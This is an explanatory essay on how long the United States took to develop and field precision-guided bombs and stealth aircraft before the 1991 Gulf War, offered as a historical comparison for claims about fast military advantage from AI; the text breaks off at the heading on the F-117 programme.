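# How long the United States took to build its precision-strike forces before the 1991 Gulf War, and what that implies for a military lead in AI

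## Why the United States sought precision weapons in the 1970s

The United States took most of two decades to turn its technical lead in precision weapons into the force it fielded in the 1991 Gulf War. This well-documented case is relevant to forecasts that a country with a small lead in advanced AI could turn it into military dominance within a few years.

In the 1970s, the United States began using better technology to counter the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its allies, an effort known as the offset strategy. Its planners were preparing for a Soviet attack on West Germany. The strategy combined precision-guided weapons (bombs, missiles and shells that correct their course towards a target after release) with stealth aircraft, airborne radar for monitoring the ground, and satellite navigation. The United States first used most of these together in combat in January and February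 1991, during Operation Desert Storm, the American-led campaign that drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

### The balance in Europe

The United States was committed through NATO to defending Western Europe against the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe. William Perry ran the Pentagon's weapons research from 1977 to 1981 and later became Secretary of Defense. He recalled in *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that the Pact had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the forces facing it. The Pentagon expected a fast armoured thrust through the Fulda Gap, low ground leading from East Germany towards Frankfurt in West Germany.

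The three-to-one ratio is a round number that the strategy's chief advocate recalled twenty years later, and it counts vehicles without regard to their quality. But quality also worried the Pentagon at the time. Its Commanders Digest (1977) warned that Soviet forces were already deploying land-warfare equipment that, in many cases, the United States would not roughly match until the early or middle 1980s. The first item on its list was dense, mobile air defence.

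The Pact's advantage in numbers was harder to counter because its armour would attack in waves, or echelons. The first would hit NATO's line, and the follow-on echelons, waiting well to the rear, would then drive through wherever the defence had thinned. Even if NATO stopped the first wave, it would have to meet the second with whatever forces it had left. When the US Army published a new fighting doctrine in 1976, the congressional staffer William Lind attacked it for neglecting this second battle (Tomes, 2004, *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*). NATO therefore needed a way to hit moving columns of armour before they reached the front, while they were still out of its troops' sight.

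*Transformation and Transition*, a history of the Pentagon's research agency (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), reports that American leaders thought it neither practical nor politically feasible to match the Warsaw Pact's numbers. For years, NATO had planned to use short-range nuclear weapons against the advancing armour if its conventional defence failed, and had relied on the larger American arsenal to deter Moscow from replying in kind.

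That threat was believable while the United States was clearly ahead. By the early 1970s the two sides had reached rough nuclear parity, and in 1978 the Soviet stockpile passed the American one for the first time, with 25,393 warheads to 24,243 (Grant, 2016). Under parity, a president who approved nuclear strikes in Germany would be putting American cities at risk, and Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that he would do it. Strategists called this danger the "decoupling" of the American deterrent from the defence of Europe. According to *Why the Cold War Offset Strategy was all about Deterrence and Stealth* (Tomes, 2015), the CIA had concluded by then that Soviet planners thought the opening of a European war could stay non-nuclear. In that case NATO would have to use nuclear weapons first.

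Political leaders might also have to decide very quickly whether to use nuclear weapons. General Donn Starry, who commanded an American corps in Germany in 1976 and 1977, did not believe they could approve their use in time to stop a Soviet armoured advance.

### What the 1973 war showed

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. They fought largely with Soviet equipment, and the Israeli air force flew American aircraft, so the Pentagon could see how the two sides' weapons performed against each other. Israel lost 100 aircraft in the first 18 days, many of them to new Soviet surface-to-air missiles, according to Tomes. The armies together lost more armour and artillery than the US Army had in Europe. They also used ammunition so fast that American planners doubted their own reserves were sufficient, and once NATO's reserves ran out, NATO would again have to rely on nuclear weapons.

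The aircraft losses mattered most, because NATO had counted on better aircraft to make up for having fewer tanks. Soviet divisions in Europe would advance under similar mobile air defences, with rapid-firing guns against low-flying aircraft and several types of missile against higher ones. Aircraft also carried many of the nuclear weapons meant for Soviet armour, so these defences threatened NATO's nuclear response as well as its conventional one. Alain Enthoven, a former senior Pentagon official, argued in 1975 that NATO's supreme commander would hold his nuclear-capable aircraft out of the conventional battle for fear of losing them, leaving even fewer to support the troops, though not every analyst agreed.

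Guided weapons had also appeared on the battlefield, including anti-tank missiles that infantry could carry. Enthusiasts saw them as a cheap way to stop a tank army. But James Carafano, whom Tomes cites, found that the data did not show guided weapons to have been decisive, and targets are easier to find in the Sinai desert's weather than in central Europe's. So although the war was strong evidence that NATO's air forces had a problem, it was rather weak evidence that guided weapons would let the army stop tanks in Europe.

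The case for precision weapons rested largely on the fact that accuracy can substitute for explosive power. A nuclear warhead can miss a group of tanks and still destroy them. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land, and early Minuteman nuclear missiles had a CEP of 1.3 to 1.7 miles. A conventional explosive is useless at that distance. The radius that a blast destroys grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance does as much good as making the warhead eight times as powerful. If the error shrinks to a few feet, a small conventional charge is enough. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued along these lines in 1974, and Henry Rowen told Congress the following year that non-nuclear warheads might replace nuclear ones for many missions.

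### From studies to a stated aim

The Pentagon was already looking for alternatives when the war broke out. The Advanced Technology Panel of its Long Range Research and Development Planning Program had first met five weeks earlier, on 31 August 1973. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Defense Nuclear Agency paid for the programme. One panel described possible wars in Europe and Asia, using real maps, actual targets and realistic timings. Other panels worked out what technologies and munitions each war would require.

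These panels studied nuclear and conventional weapons together, and they had not been asked to abolish the nuclear option. The Advanced Technology Panel finished its report on 30 April 1975. According to Van Atta and colleagues, the main idea to come out of the whole effort was that the United States could respond with accurate strikes from a distance instead of relying mainly on nuclear weapons. A later study for the Defense Nuclear Agency predicted in detail how the Pact would attack. It suggested that NATO could break up the assault with a few nuclear weapons for each Army division, or with conventional weapons if they were accurate enough.

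Meeting that proviso meant finding the tanks, sending their location to a missile or aircraft, and getting a weapon there before they moved. The panel argued in its report that one effort had to cover all of these tasks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, reviewed the pieces, concluded that they could work together, and recommended a demonstration. This became Assault Breaker, a test of radar-guided missiles against armour behind the front. Tomes (2014), in *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, names the board's 1976 summer study among the work from which researchers learned what a commander in Europe would need.

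Malcolm Currie turned the studies into budgets. He became Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief of research, in 1973 or 1974 (the histories differ). He came from Hughes's research laboratory and was the first director with a background mainly in electronics; his predecessors had all come from nuclear weapons. Currie told Congress that about 40 per cent of the research and development money planned for fiscal year 1977, more than $4 billion, would go to tactical forces, which fight on the battlefield. He also put George Heilmeier, another electronics specialist, in charge of DARPA and told him to take on a few large projects that could make a difference against the Soviet build-up.

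Harold Brown became Secretary of Defense in 1977 and brought in Perry to succeed Currie, with the higher rank of under secretary. Perry kept Heilmeier on and took over the projects already running. Van Atta and colleagues credit him with turning a plan for technology into a plan for defence as a whole, then using Brown's authority to push it through the Pentagon and Congress. DARPA's budget almost doubled between 1977 and 1981.

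Perry told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1978 that American forces should be able to see every high-value target on the battlefield at any time, make a direct hit on any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit. If the United States exploited its lead in guided weapons, he said, it could deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". General William DePuy, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, had made a similar point in 1974: "What can be seen, can be hit. What can be hit can be killed."

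Critics told Perry that the equipment was too delicate to work in the confusion of combat, and that ordinary soldiers and airmen would be unable to operate or repair it. The Warsaw Pact dissolved without attacking, so nobody found out whether the critics were right about a war against it.

### Who develops a weapon and who fields it

Perry's aim depended on both DARPA and the armed services (chiefly the Army, Navy and Air Force), which approach new weapons differently. The government created DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Companies and universities do all of the agency's research. Its programme managers pay them to attempt projects that the services consider too risky or too remote from their present needs. DARPA can show that a weapon is possible, but it cannot equip forces with it. The services decide what weapons they require, buy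 them, train people to use them and maintain them. They generally spend their own research budgets on improving what they already operate.

A weapon normally starts in research, where scientists and engineers find out whether a component such as a sensor can do what its designers hope. A demonstration then puts the components together and shows that they work, often only once or twice and under favourable conditions. The Department of the Army's *Justification of Estimates for Fiscal Year 1979* (1978) lists this early work under "technology base" and "advanced technology development". Next, engineering development produces a design that a factory can build in quantity and a mechanic can maintain, and production follows. In the 1970s the Pentagon marked entry into these last two stages with formal decisions, Milestone 2 for engineering development and Milestone 3 for production. Some time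 after production begins, the service declares a first unit equipped and trained, a date called initial operational capability, though most of the force does not yet have the weapon.

DARPA's role usually ends once it has demonstrated a technology, and many projects stall at that point. Van Atta and colleagues found that the services were rarely eager to adopt them. A really new weapon tends to compete with something a service already has or wants. It also arrives unfinished, so the service that accepts it must pay to make it reliable. Even after a good demonstration, a weapon could therefore go unused for years unless someone senior to both DARPA and the services insisted on adopting it. In the 1970s the chief of research, to whom DARPA reported, did so with the Secretary of Defense's support.

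Brown saw the contest with Moscow partly as a test of how well each country turned technology and productive capacity into military strength. He described the two countries as "roughly comparable" in both, and wanted the United States to do this better. He thought it was held back by "a highly stereotyped system of acquisition" that had grown up in reaction to past failures. His reforms included requiring programmes to produce a new document, the Mission Element Need Statement, on top of the existing ones.

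### The "Second Offset", and whether it was one strategy

Histories now often call this effort the Second Offset, but the number is recent. Gregory Kantz, an Air Force major at the Marine Corps staff college, records that Chuck Hagel, then Secretary of Defense, directed the Pentagon on 3 September 2014 to develop a Third Offset Strategy. Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, the New Look, then became the first offset, and the effort of the 1970s became the second. The word "offset" is older. According to Van Atta and colleagues, Brown and Perry used "Offset Strategy" as their own label in the late 1970s, although the source they cite is a 1994 magazine profile of Perry.

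Perry had no doubt that the programmes formed a single strategy. He described a "reconnaissance strike force" made up of precision weapons, stealth aircraft to deliver them, and reconnaissance to find their targets, and he wrote after the Gulf War that five administrations had pursued the strategy consistently. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), the second volume of the DARPA history, likewise calls the programmes "an interlinked set of technology developments". This view makes technical sense, because a guided bomb is no use without a target to aim at and an aircraft that survives long enough to release it. Perry's plan in *The FY 1979 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development, and Acquisition* (1978) is also evidence that the strategy was designed at the time, since its first section is headed "The Investment Strategy".

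Still, the picture of a single, coherent strategy owes a good deal to hindsight. Tomes, who thinks the strategy was real and important, concedes that the Pentagon never formalised it as a programme, and that Brown and Perry were pulling together previously diffuse support. Several parts of it began separately. The Pentagon conceived the GPS satellite navigation system in 1973, and the Air Force took delivery of its first production AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, for testing in 1975. General William Westmoreland had described a battlefield of sensors, data links and automatic fire control as early as 1969. Grant notes that programmes could start with one purpose and prove useful for another, and that debates over nuclear strategy usually overshadowed the offset effort at the time.

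The participants also disagree on when the effort began. Brown traced the idea to Project Forecast, a 1963 Air Force study. Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defence in 2014, dated it from the 1973 planning programme. In a 2014 speech, Hagel credited Brown and Perry with establishing that programme, but it had reported almost two years before either man took up his post.

The Pentagon seems to have had one problem and, by about 1975, one broad idea for solving it. Senior officials began deliberately coordinating the work in 1977, when some of the programmes were already running, and each programme kept its own sponsor and pace. Any estimate of how long the build-up took therefore depends on the starting date. Desert Storm came a little over seventeen years after the first panel met and about fourteen after Perry's appointment, but neither figure describes how long any particular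 weapon took. Laser-guided bombs, for example, had already brought down bridges in North Vietnam in 1972.

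## Laser-guided bombs from Vietnam to 1991

The laser-guided bomb is older than the offset strategy. American crews first used it in combat in 1968, less than two years after the first test drop, and in 1972 it destroyed targets that had survived years of ordinary bombing. But the Air Force was very slow to equip enough aircraft to use it, and in 1991 most of the American attack aircraft in the Gulf still could not guide one without help.

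### How the bomb finds its target

A soldier on the ground or the crew of an aircraft first marks the target with a laser device called a designator, holding the beam there until the bomb lands. The beam is invisible infrared light, sent in coded pulses. Kopp (1992) explains in *Desert Storm Precision Guided Munitions* that the code lets each bomb follow its own laser when crews are attacking several targets at once. The code also makes it harder for defenders to lure a bomb away with a light of their own.

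The target scatters the laser light back upwards in a widening cone, which aircrews call the basket. In Vietnam the basket was almost a mile across at 12,000 feet, the recommended height for releasing the bomb. The bomb only has to be dropped somewhere inside the basket, either by the aircraft with the laser or by a different one.

A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary, unpowered bomb with a guidance kit bolted on. In the first version, described in *Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002), a lens focused laser light reflected from the target onto a coin-sized silicon disc divided into four quarters. All four quarters received equal light when the bomb was heading straight for the target. If it drifted off, one quarter received more light than the others, and the electronics moved a pair of fins to bring the light back to the centre.

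The fins had no setting between straight and fully deflected, so the bomb zigzagged down, with smaller swings as it neared the target. Engineers called this "bang-bang" control, after the noise the fins made. The lens and detector sat in a free-swinging housing shaped like a badminton shuttlecock, which the airflow kept pointed in the bomb's direction of travel. The housing did the job of a gyroscope, which the designers of earlier guided bombs had thought essential, at a fraction of the cost.

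Laser guidance fails when cloud, smoke or dust hides the target from the crew, blocks the beam on its way down, or stops the reflection from reaching the bomb. After the Gulf War, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that sensors advertised as working in bad weather were less capable than the Pentagon had reported, or did not work at all, in cloud, smoke, dust or high humidity.

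The crew with the laser must also hold it on the target for the whole fall, which took about 30 seconds in Vietnam. If a missile forces them to turn away before the bomb hits, the bomb loses its guidance. A bomb that misses the basket, the zone where it can detect the laser light, falls like an unguided one. Finally, the number of laser designators limits how many targets an air force can attack at once.

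### How accuracy changes the number of bombs

Planners can estimate how many bombs a target needs from the CEP, the radius within which half of them land. Suppose that the misses scatter evenly around the aim point and follow a bell curve. The chance that one bomb lands within a distance R of the aim point is then

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and P is one half, which matches the definition of CEP. The chance that n bombs all miss is (1 − P)^n, so a planner who wants at least a 90 per cent chance of one or more hits needs enough bombs to make (1 − P)^n at most 0.1.

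Suppose a bomb will destroy a target if it lands within 10 metres. With a CEP of 60 metres, each bomb has about a 2 per cent chance, and the planner needs about 120 bombs. With a CEP of 3 metres, one bomb has a better than 99.9 per cent chance. As long as the CEP is much larger than the target, the number of bombs needed grows with the square of the CEP, so doubling the CEP quadruples the number.

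A CEP of 60 metres would have been good for bombing in the 1960s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (2010) puts the average at the start of the Vietnam War at 420 feet, or 128 metres. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 545 bombs for the same target, and aircraft have to carry them all past the defending guns.

### From a weekend proposal to combat trials

The US Army had the idea for laser-guided weapons first. *The Laser-Guided Bomb* (DeLeon, 1974) starts its history in 1962 at the Army's Redstone Arsenal, where a scientist named David Salonimer wanted one for use against tanks. Army leaders thought it impractical and would not pay to develop it. He spent the next few years working on the laser itself with the little money he had.

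The Air Force became interested in laser guidance because its bombs kept missing bridges in North Vietnam. The bridge at Thanh Hoa, south of Hanoi, carried the only railway towards the battlefields in the south. On 3 April 1965, 79 aircraft attacked it with 638 bombs of 750 pounds each, as well as rockets and missiles. The Air Force lost five aircraft, and the bridge remained standing. Two months later Colonel Joseph Davis, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, showed photographs of it to Weldon Word, an engineer from the electronics company Texas Instruments who was looking for missile work. They counted more than 800 craters around the bridge. Davis wanted a bomb that crews could drop from 12,000 feet and that would routinely land within 30 feet of its target.

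Word and a colleague wrote a proposal by hand over a weekend. They priced a dozen bombs at $99,000 because contracts above $100,000 had to go through a long approval process. To stay within that price, the team reused electronics from a missile the company already made, cut the fins from sheet aluminium in the model shop, and tested the bomb's shape by dropping ten-inch models into a swimming pool.

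The first bomb fell at Eglin on 28 July 1966 and missed by 148 feet. Davis and Word had not yet met in April 1965, the date that the reference page *Texas Instruments Paveway I & Pave Storm* gives for the first successful drop. The third and fourth bombs missed by several hundred feet, the fourth because someone had wired its steering backwards. The next four missed by an average of 19.5 feet. In January 1967 the last of the series, a 3,000-pound bomb, destroyed a wooden footbridge that the testers had built as a target.

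A rival design from the Autonetics division of North American Aviation came within 24 feet of the target on its third drop. But the bomb used a gyroscope, needed special wiring in the aircraft, and had to lock on to the target before release while the pilot dived straight at it. The Air Force chose the Texas Instruments version, which worked on any aircraft that could carry an ordinary bomb.

Even then, the office that had paid for the prototypes wanted Texas Instruments to stop for a year or more so that Autonetics could catch up. Davis bypassed the office by assembling eight generals from operational commands, who listened to Word for about twenty minutes and endorsed his bomb. Gillespie's account of this episode rests mainly on an interview with Word, who had reason to remember the officials as obstructive and the bomb as the obvious winner. DeLeon, writing much closer to the events, also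 attributes the short development time partly to delegated decisions, reserve funds available at short notice, and early and repeated testing.

The 8th Tactical Fighter Wing took the bomb into combat from Ubon, Thailand, between May and August 1968. A version built on an old 750-pound bomb had a CEP of 75 feet, which was much less accurate than Davis had asked for. The version built on the more streamlined 2,000-pound Mark 84 had a CEP of 20 feet, and one in four scored a direct hit.

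By then few major targets were left, because President Johnson had announced on 31 March that the United States would stop bombing most of North Vietnam, where the big bridges and power stations were. For the next four years crews used the new bombs mainly on roads, caves, guns and parked trucks, most of them in Laos. The Air Force used the time to improve the designators and train crews. The price of a guidance kit fell from about $10,000 for the prototypes to about $3,000 by 1972.

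### The bridges of 1972

North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery on 30 March 1972, and President Nixon resumed the bombing of the North. On 27 April crews from Ubon returned to the Thanh Hoa bridge, but heavy cloud made their lasers useless. Instead they used television-guided bombs, which home on a patch of contrast the crew selects before release. The bombs damaged the roadway but did not bring down a span.

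On 13 May the weather was better. Twelve F-4 fighters attacked with laser-guided bombs (Gillespie counts 24 bombs, Air & Space Forces Magazine 26) and knocked the western span off its abutment, which about 870 sorties over seven years had failed to do. The bombs were also heavier than before, at 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, and the bridge required that power as well as accuracy. In 1965, radio-steered Bullpup missiles had hit it, but their 250-pound warheads did no real damage.

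Three days earlier, laser-guided bombs had brought down a span of the mile-long Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi, which stayed closed until the following March. On 10 June they wrecked the generators of the Lang Chi power station, the largest in North Vietnam, without breaching the dam beside it. American planners had kept Lang Chi off the target list throughout the earlier campaign because of the dam. Besides saving bombs, the new accuracy let political leaders approve attacks they had previously considered too dangerous to civilians.

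An Air Force study rated laser-guided bombs 100 to 200 times as effective as ordinary bombs against very hard targets. The Air Force was assessing its own weapon, but the figure is close to the 120 to one in the example above. Laser-guided bombs were also useful against moving armies. In 1972 they were used in about 10 per cent of the attacks on tanks but accounted for 22 per cent of the tanks destroyed.

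The record also shows where the simple hit formula overestimates the chance of a hit. Between February 1972 and February 1973 the Air Force dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs. About 5,100 were direct hits and another 4,000 came close. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Target Designators and Precision Guided Munitions* says that most of those that did not hit directly landed within 25 feet. The remaining 1,400 or so, roughly one in eight, landed farther away. If guidance had always worked, such wide misses should have been very rare, given how many bombs hit exactly. More likely, a bomb either guided well or, because of a fault, a cloud or a lost beam, hardly guided at all. With one failure in eight, a crew would need two bombs for a 90 per cent chance of a hit, however small the CEP.

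### Better bombs and night targeting

The Air Force called its laser-guided bombs Paveway. Word later said the first generation was "just riddled with problems" because his team had designed it in a hurry, and Paveway II was largely an effort to fix them. In 1976 Texas Instruments won a contract for nearly 8,000 Paveway II kits. The new kits had more reliable electronics and cheaper parts, and their tail fins folded until release, so an aircraft could carry more bombs. They still used bang-bang steering, in which the control fins deflect fully or not at all. Kopp gives a circular error probable of about 20 feet, meaning that half the bombs would land within that distance of the aim point.

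Paveway II worked best from medium or high altitude, but crews preparing for a war in Europe expected to fly very low to stay beneath the Warsaw Pact's radar and missiles. When dropped that low, the bomb tended to fall short, because it steered straight for the laser spot as soon as its seeker detected it and then ran out of speed. Texas Instruments began work on Paveway III in 1980. It had an autopilot that first flew the bomb towards the target on an efficient path, a seeker that scanned for the laser, and fins that moved only as far as each correction required. Paveway III entered service in 1986 at three to four times the price of Paveway II, so the Air Force kept buying both.

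Engineers also improved what the bomb could destroy. The BLU-109, a 2,000-pound bomb with a hardened case, entered service in 1985. It could break through thick concrete before exploding, which made bunkers and aircraft shelters vulnerable. (For the deepest Iraqi bunkers the Air Force had to improvise a heavier bomb, the GBU-28, during the crisis itself.)

The designators changed most. The first for a fighter, which crews called the Zot, was a box on the left rail of the F-4's rear cockpit. The pilot had to fly a steady left-hand circle around the target while the man behind him aimed the laser through the canopy. Pave Knife, a pod under the wing, replaced the Zot on some aircraft before the 1972 campaign. Its laser swivelled to stay on the target, so the aircraft could manoeuvre and drop its own bombs. Its successor, Pave Spike, worked only in daylight. Pave Tack then combined the laser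 with an infrared camera, which forms a picture from heat, so fast jets could find and mark targets at night. F-111 bombers first used it in combat over Libya in 1986.

### Why it was still a minority weapon

Desert Storm began nearly nineteen years after the attack on Thanh Hoa, yet guided weapons of all kinds made up only about 8 per cent of the munitions coalition aircraft dropped. Production of the kits does not explain this low share, since Texas Instruments was already making more than 2,000 a month in 1972.

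Few aircraft could mark targets. In 1972 the wing at Ubon had seven F-4s with Pave Knife, which could mark their own targets, and twelve with the Zot, which mainly marked targets for other aircraft. The Zot required flying in a steady circle, which was too dangerous around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, so attacks on the best-defended targets in the country depended on the seven aircraft with Pave Knife.

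It is unclear how many aircraft could mark their own targets in 1980. The number had certainly grown, because Pave Spike was in service, but it did not work at night.

The figures for 1991 are better, though they count aircraft rather than working pods. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had 693 fighters, bombers and attack aircraft in the Gulf on 1 February. The 42 F-117 stealth aircraft had built-in designators and the 64 F-111Fs used Pave Tack. Together they made up 106 aircraft, or 15 per cent of the total. There were also 48 F-15Es, but an Air Force white paper that PBS republished says they deployed with navigation pods and received targeting pods later. If every F-15E had received a targeting pod, the share would have been only 22 per cent.

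The Navy's A-6s could also drop laser-guided bombs, but its newer F/A-18s could not mark targets for such bombs. Only a third of Navy and Marine Corps F/A-18s had infrared targeting systems, and those systems had no laser, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation*. Britain's Tornado bombers had the same problem and needed old Buccaneers with Pave Spike laser pods to mark their targets, because the Tornado's own pod was still in development.

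Habit partly explains this slow spread. Throughout the Vietnam War the Air Force gave its laser-guided bombs to a single wing. In 1971 the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Killpack, complained that the staff who matched weapons to targets knew little about the bombs and thought them too expensive for routine use. His wing, however, had found them cheaper than ordinary bombs for many routine targets. After the war the United States used no guided weapons in combat for thirteen years, until a raid on Libya that had mixed results. By 1991 tactics manuals recommended the bombs for single fixed targets deep in enemy territory. Planners considered them unsuitable against tanks, although the bombs had destroyed more than 100 tanks in Vietnam.

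There were also sound military objections to laser-guided bombs. A crew that has to keep a laser on its target for half a minute is exposed to enemy fire. Soviet-built defences had badly damaged Israel's air force in 1973, which made the tactic look close to suicidal in Europe, where cloud would often hide the target anyway. Some generals preferred weapons that let the aircraft turn away at once, and the Air Force divided its money among several kinds of guided weapon. It developed the GBU-15, a television-guided bomb that cost about ten times as much as a comparable laser-guided one, and bought thousands of Maverick missiles, which use a television or infrared picture to home in on a target.

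These objections explain the delay better than neglect does, but they applied to one particular war. In Iraq, once the coalition had suppressed the main air defences, its crews could bomb from medium altitude, where even Paveway II worked well. They could have used far more designators than they had. Gillespie notes that the Pentagon, in its 1992 report to Congress, listed the fact that many of its aircraft could not use guided weapons among the operation's most serious shortcomings.

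## Stealth aircraft from the first studies to the F-117

By 1972 a few aircraft with laser-guided bombs could bring down a bridge, but they needed a large escort to reach it. In the raid on the Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi, 16 F-4s carried the bombs. Van Atta and colleagues count another 27 aircraft sent to counter the defences. Eight scattered metal foil to confuse the radars, four jammed them, and 15 attacked the radars that guided missiles.

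Stealth was meant to let strike aircraft attack without an escort. If radar detects an aircraft too late for the defenders to shoot, one pilot can fly to a well-defended target and hold a laser on it until the bomb lands. The United States took nine years to go from the first informal proposal, in 1974, to the first unit equipped with a stealth aircraft, the F-117. It took almost seven more years to complete the fleet of 59.

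### How shaping and coatings defeat radar

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and detects the echoes. An aircraft's radar cross section measures, in square metres, how strongly the aircraft reflects those waves back to the receiver. The cross section depends much more on the aircraft's shape than on its size, and it changes with the radar's frequency and the angle at which the waves hit the aircraft.

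The strength of the echo also depends on distance, as the U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation* works out step by step. A radar transmits with power P, and its antenna concentrates the beam by a factor G. At a distance R the power has spread over a sphere of area 4πR², so each square metre receives PG/(4πR²). Multiplying this by the radar cross section, σ, gives the power that the aircraft scatters back. The echo then spreads over a second sphere of the same size on its way home, where an antenna with an effective area A collects

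received power = P × G × σ × A / (4πR²)²

Distance therefore enters as R⁴. The radar detects the aircraft once the received power reaches some minimum, and solving for that distance gives

maximum range = K × σ^(1/4)

where K depends only on the radar. Because range falls only with the fourth root of the cross section, modest reductions achieve little. Cutting the cross section tenfold shortens the range by 44 per cent, and halving the range takes a sixteenfold cut. To shorten it tenfold, the designer has to cut the cross section 10,000-fold.

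A cut that large leaves the defenders much less time to react. Suppose a radar detects an ordinary fighter at 200 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres an hour, the fighter takes 12 minutes to reach the radar. If the radar detects a stealth aircraft flying at the same speed only at 20 kilometres, the defenders have 72 seconds to notice it, track it and fire. The area each radar covers also shrinks a hundredfold, which opens gaps between radars that a pilot can fly through.

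Most of the reduction in radar echo comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat metal panel reflects radar much as a mirror reflects light, so tilting it sends the strong echo away from the radar. Designers also line up the aircraft's edges so that unavoidable echoes leave in only a few directions. They hide the engine's fan blades, which reflect strongly, and place the bombs inside the aircraft. Absorbent coatings turn part of the remaining radar energy into heat.

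Aronstein (1996), in *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology*, writes that engineers had been adding coatings to existing aircraft since before the Second World War, with little or no success. By the late 1950s they were beginning to see that they had to design an aircraft for a low radar cross section from the start. Lockheed tried this on its spy planes of the 1960s, the A-12 and the SR-71, and cut their cross sections about a hundredfold. By the fourth-root rule, that reduces a radar's range only to about a third.

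Shaping also has a weakness, because a network of receivers in different places can pick up the echoes it deflects away from the transmitting radar. *RIS-aided Radar Detection Architectures with Application to Low-RCS Targets* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks as effective against stealth, but they are costly and hard to synchronise. Radars that use very low frequencies may often detect stealth aircraft too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999). Designers concentrate on the higher frequencies that defenders use to aim missiles, so a defender may know that a stealth aircraft is somewhere nearby and still be unable to hit it.

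### A Soviet theory and an American computer program

Until the mid-1970s, designers could measure a model's radar cross section on a test range and alter the model by trial and error, but they had no good way to calculate the cross section of a whole aircraft. The equations that govern radio waves were a century old, but they have exact solutions only for a few simple shapes, such as a sphere or an infinite wedge.

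One common approximation, physical optics, treats each point on a surface as if it lay on an infinite flat plane. It works in the middle of a flat panel but fails near the edges, where the electric currents set up by the radar wave change direction. This error matters little on an ordinary aircraft, because the mirror-like reflections are much stronger than the waves scattered by the edges. But if the designer tilts the surfaces to send those reflections away from the radar, the edge-scattered waves may be the strongest remaining echo.

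Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist in Moscow, worked out a correction to physical optics that engineers could add wherever a surface had an edge. He derived it by subtracting the physical optics prediction for a wedge from the exact solution. Aronstein reports that Ufimtsev published the work openly in 1962 and that the US Air Force translated it in September 1971 and offered it to American aircraft companies.

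In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret-projects division, came across the translation. He saw that a computer could predict the cross section of a whole aircraft if it consisted only of shapes the formulas covered. Lockheed finished the program, ECHO I, in less than six weeks. The program calculated the echo from each flat panel and added up the results.

ECHO I could calculate in only two dimensions, and the computers of the time could not handle a complex curved surface, so Lockheed's designers built the aircraft out of flat facets, whose echoes they could predict. They called the first result the Hopeless Diamond. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) that when they put a model of it in front of a radar, the screen stayed blank until a crow landed on the model.

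Ufimtsev's paper probably deserves less credit than Rich gave it. Rich called it "the Rosetta Stone" of stealth, according to the National Security Archive, which has published the translation. But an American, J. B. Keller, had developed a parallel theory of edges in the 1950s, and Northrop, Lockheed's main rival, already cited Ufimtsev in its own reports. Lockheed's advantage was a computer program that let its designers compare shapes before building anything. The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev's theory first but showed little interest in it.

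### From Harvey to Have Blue

In 1974 Chuck Myers, who directed air warfare programmes in the Pentagon's research office, suggested to Robert Moore of DARPA a small combat aircraft that would be hard to detect by radar, heat, sound or sight. Myers named the idea Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a popular play. Soon afterwards Currie, the chief of research, circulated a memo complaining that Pentagon research lacked innovation and inviting radical proposals. Moore proposed Harvey under the name "High Stealth Aircraft".

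DARPA asked five companies how low an aircraft's radar cross section would have to be to get past air defences, and whether they could build an aircraft that met that figure. McDonnell Douglas worked out the figure but could not design an aircraft to match it. DARPA had not invited Lockheed, because the company's spy planes for the CIA were so secret that DARPA did not know what it had achieved. Once the CIA allowed Lockheed to share its results, the company joined the study for a fee of $1, according to DARPA's *Stealth*. By the summer of 1975, Lockheed and Northrop had designs that met the figure on paper.

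George Heilmeier, DARPA's director, would not pay for a flying demonstrator unless the Air Force backed it. The Air Force saw little use for an aircraft that would be slow, clumsy and confined to the night, and it wanted its money for the fighter that became the F-16. General Alton Slay at first refused to contribute $10 million, according to *The Advent of Stealth*, a history by Pioneers of Stealth, an association of people who worked on the aircraft. Currie appealed to Slay's superiors, and General David Jones, the Air Force's chief of staff, agreed on condition that the money would not come out of existing programmes, above all the F-16. Moore later said that DARPA should have been prepared to go ahead without the Air Force, which would have had to join in once an aircraft had flown past a radar undetected.

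Lockheed beat Northrop in a contest between large models mounted on poles, and in April 1976 it won the contract for two demonstrators, called Have Blue. The government offered $20 million, and Lockheed, which had just lost billions on an airliner, added $10 million of its own.

The first Have Blue flew in December 1977, 20 months after the contract. The designers left out everything they did not need to show that such a shape could fly and stay hidden. The aircraft had no weapons or pressurised cockpit, could not refuel in the air, and weighed about a quarter as much as the later F-117. Both Have Blues crashed during the trials, the second with only two or three flights left. By then the trials had shown that the shape could both fly and stay hidden. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* (2001) puts Have Blue's radar cross section at about that of a ball bearing, thousands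 of times smaller than that of the stealthiest aircraft the Air Force then had.

### The F-117 programme

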